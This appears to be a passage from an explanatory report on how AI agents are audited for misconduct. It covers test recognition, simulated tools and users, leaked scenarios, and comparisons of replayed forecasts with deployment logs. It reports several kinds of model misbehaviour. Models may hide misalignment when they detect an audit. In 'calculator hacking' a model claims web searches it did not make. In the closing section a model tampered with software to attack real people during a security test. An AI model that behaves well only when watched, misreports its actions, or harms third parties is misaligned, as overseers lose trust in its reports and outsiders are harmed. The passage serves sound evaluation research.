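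For most targets, the rate of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same. Several models took less unprompted initiative, but the transcripts suggested that some had missed the opportunities to misbehave, which the revised scenarios placed later and surrounded with routine material. A tester who looked only at the scores could mistake this for better conduct. Testers should therefore record whether the agent noticed the opportunity, and separately count the runs in which it didn't.

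Version 3 has an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic says runs the target with its real system prompt and inside its real scaffold. For the scheduling assistant, the test would use the product's own instructions and code, so the auditor wouldn't have to imitate them. Dish makes the environment more realistic, but it won't make a request believable if no real user would make it.

### Simulated tools and people

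An agent that doesn't suspect a test can still behave differently than in real use, because a simulated tool or person gives it different information than a real one would. Testers can't always avoid simulation, since an unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the harm they want to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A judge then compared real and simulated continuations of each session. It took the simulated one for real in 11.6% of pairs at first, and in 49.5% after the simulator received four aids:

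- the record of the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical reply
- the codebase as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their replies
- read-only access to network services

The researchers had refined the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, improving the judge as well, so a different judge might find flaws that this one missed. For the scheduling assistant, logs of real timeouts would show how long the room-booking tool takes to fail and how often the booking goes through anyway.

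People are harder to imitate than tools. A simulated user may be more patient than a real one, explain the request more fully, or never abandon the conversation. Laban and Hayashi checked their user simulator and found that it rarely made mistakes that hurt the model, but a simulator can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike real people. A direct test would randomly assign the same booking tasks to real people and simulated users, give both the same assistant, and compare success rates and kinds of failure. If real users give up when the assistant asks a fourth question and simulated users answer it, equal success rates on easy tasks would be weak evidence that the rates would match on hard ones.

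Testing with real users' recorded messages avoids part of the problem, but the messages, like any fixed script, don't change in response to what the new agent says. Williams and colleagues therefore generated only one new response per ChatGPT conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. But a single response is still a poor test of behaviour that develops over many turns, such as the effects of precedent.

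### Leaked scenarios

If a published scenario enters a model's training data, the model may learn the expected response to it. An assistant could then handle Dana's duplicate email correctly and still pay a duplicate invoice. This exposure can also help a model recognise a test. In the 2025 study of nine models, the strongest could name particular benchmarks.

Keeping a test suite private protects its answers but doesn't prevent models from recognising it as a test. OpenAI's private coding test was almost as recognisable to GPT-5.2 as the public SWE-Bench, and the classifier seems to have relied mostly on the format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py.

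To check whether published scenarios leaked into a model's training data, a tester can write new scenarios as similar as possible to them and compare the model's scores on the two sets. A gap could mean that the new scenarios are harder, so the tester should also run a model trained before publication. If the older model scores 70% on both sets and the newer one scores 90% on the published set and 75% on the new set, the 15-point gap is probably because the newer model saw the published scenarios in training. This comparison can still fail if the newer model has learned from other people's descriptions of the idea behind the scenarios.

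Recent real conversations are less likely to have leaked into training data, but they can still end up there. Williams and colleagues took theirs from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so a developer who replays such conversations has to keep them out of training.

### Comparing forecasts with logged behaviour

Williams and colleagues compared how models behaved in replayed conversations with how they behaved after release. In each replay, a new model continued a ChatGPT conversation that a user had held with an earlier model. A GPT-5 judge checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misconduct and later applied the same criteria to real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

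When a kind of misconduct became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays usually predicted the direction of the change. They did so in 12 of the 13 cases that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. The Challenging Prompts predicted the direction in only 7 of the 13. Prompts that are useful for finding failures may therefore be a poor guide to whether those failures are becoming more common.

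Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast of no change would also capture much of this correlation, because some kinds of misconduct are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the replays were closer to the actual rates than a no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replays were closer in 8.

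The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that only the software differed. They found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

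Outside testers can use a less accurate version of the method. Its average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private data.

In each of these comparisons, the same judge scored the forecasts and the real traffic, so any misconduct it can't detect would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate. Ordinary conversations also rarely give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* therefore combines replays with fixed tests and with auditors that search for rare failures.

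### Does awareness void a clean result?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that if models often detect that they are being audited and can then hide their misalignment, we shouldn't expect audits to catch a misaligned model. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that this weakens behavioural tests as evidence. The 2025 experiment with edited reasoning provides experimental evidence for this concern.

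A test score may still be informative when a model recognises that it is being tested. In OpenAI's study of warnings, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, even though the test understated how well all six behaved. That supports using the test to compare models, but the sample was small and none of the models is known to have been hiding anything. A model that deliberately behaved well in tests could move to the top of the ranking.

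Researchers can limit the possible size of the hidden gap by varying the agent's awareness of being tested. Since s − u can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed m₀ − m₁. If misconduct stays below 1% after researchers suppress the agent's suspicion, test recognition alone can't account for a hidden rate above 1%. This only works if the suppression removes the suspicion, which is difficult to confirm when the agent doesn't state it. Without such a check, a clean result is weak evidence against deliberate concealment. It is much better evidence about ordinary faults, such as answering a duplicate email, where the agent has no plan to hide and the main risk is that it takes more care in tests.

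An agent's awareness that it is being tested casts less doubt on bad results than on clean ones. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An agent that misbehaves only when it thinks it is in a simulation will still do harm when it mistakes a real situation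 for one.
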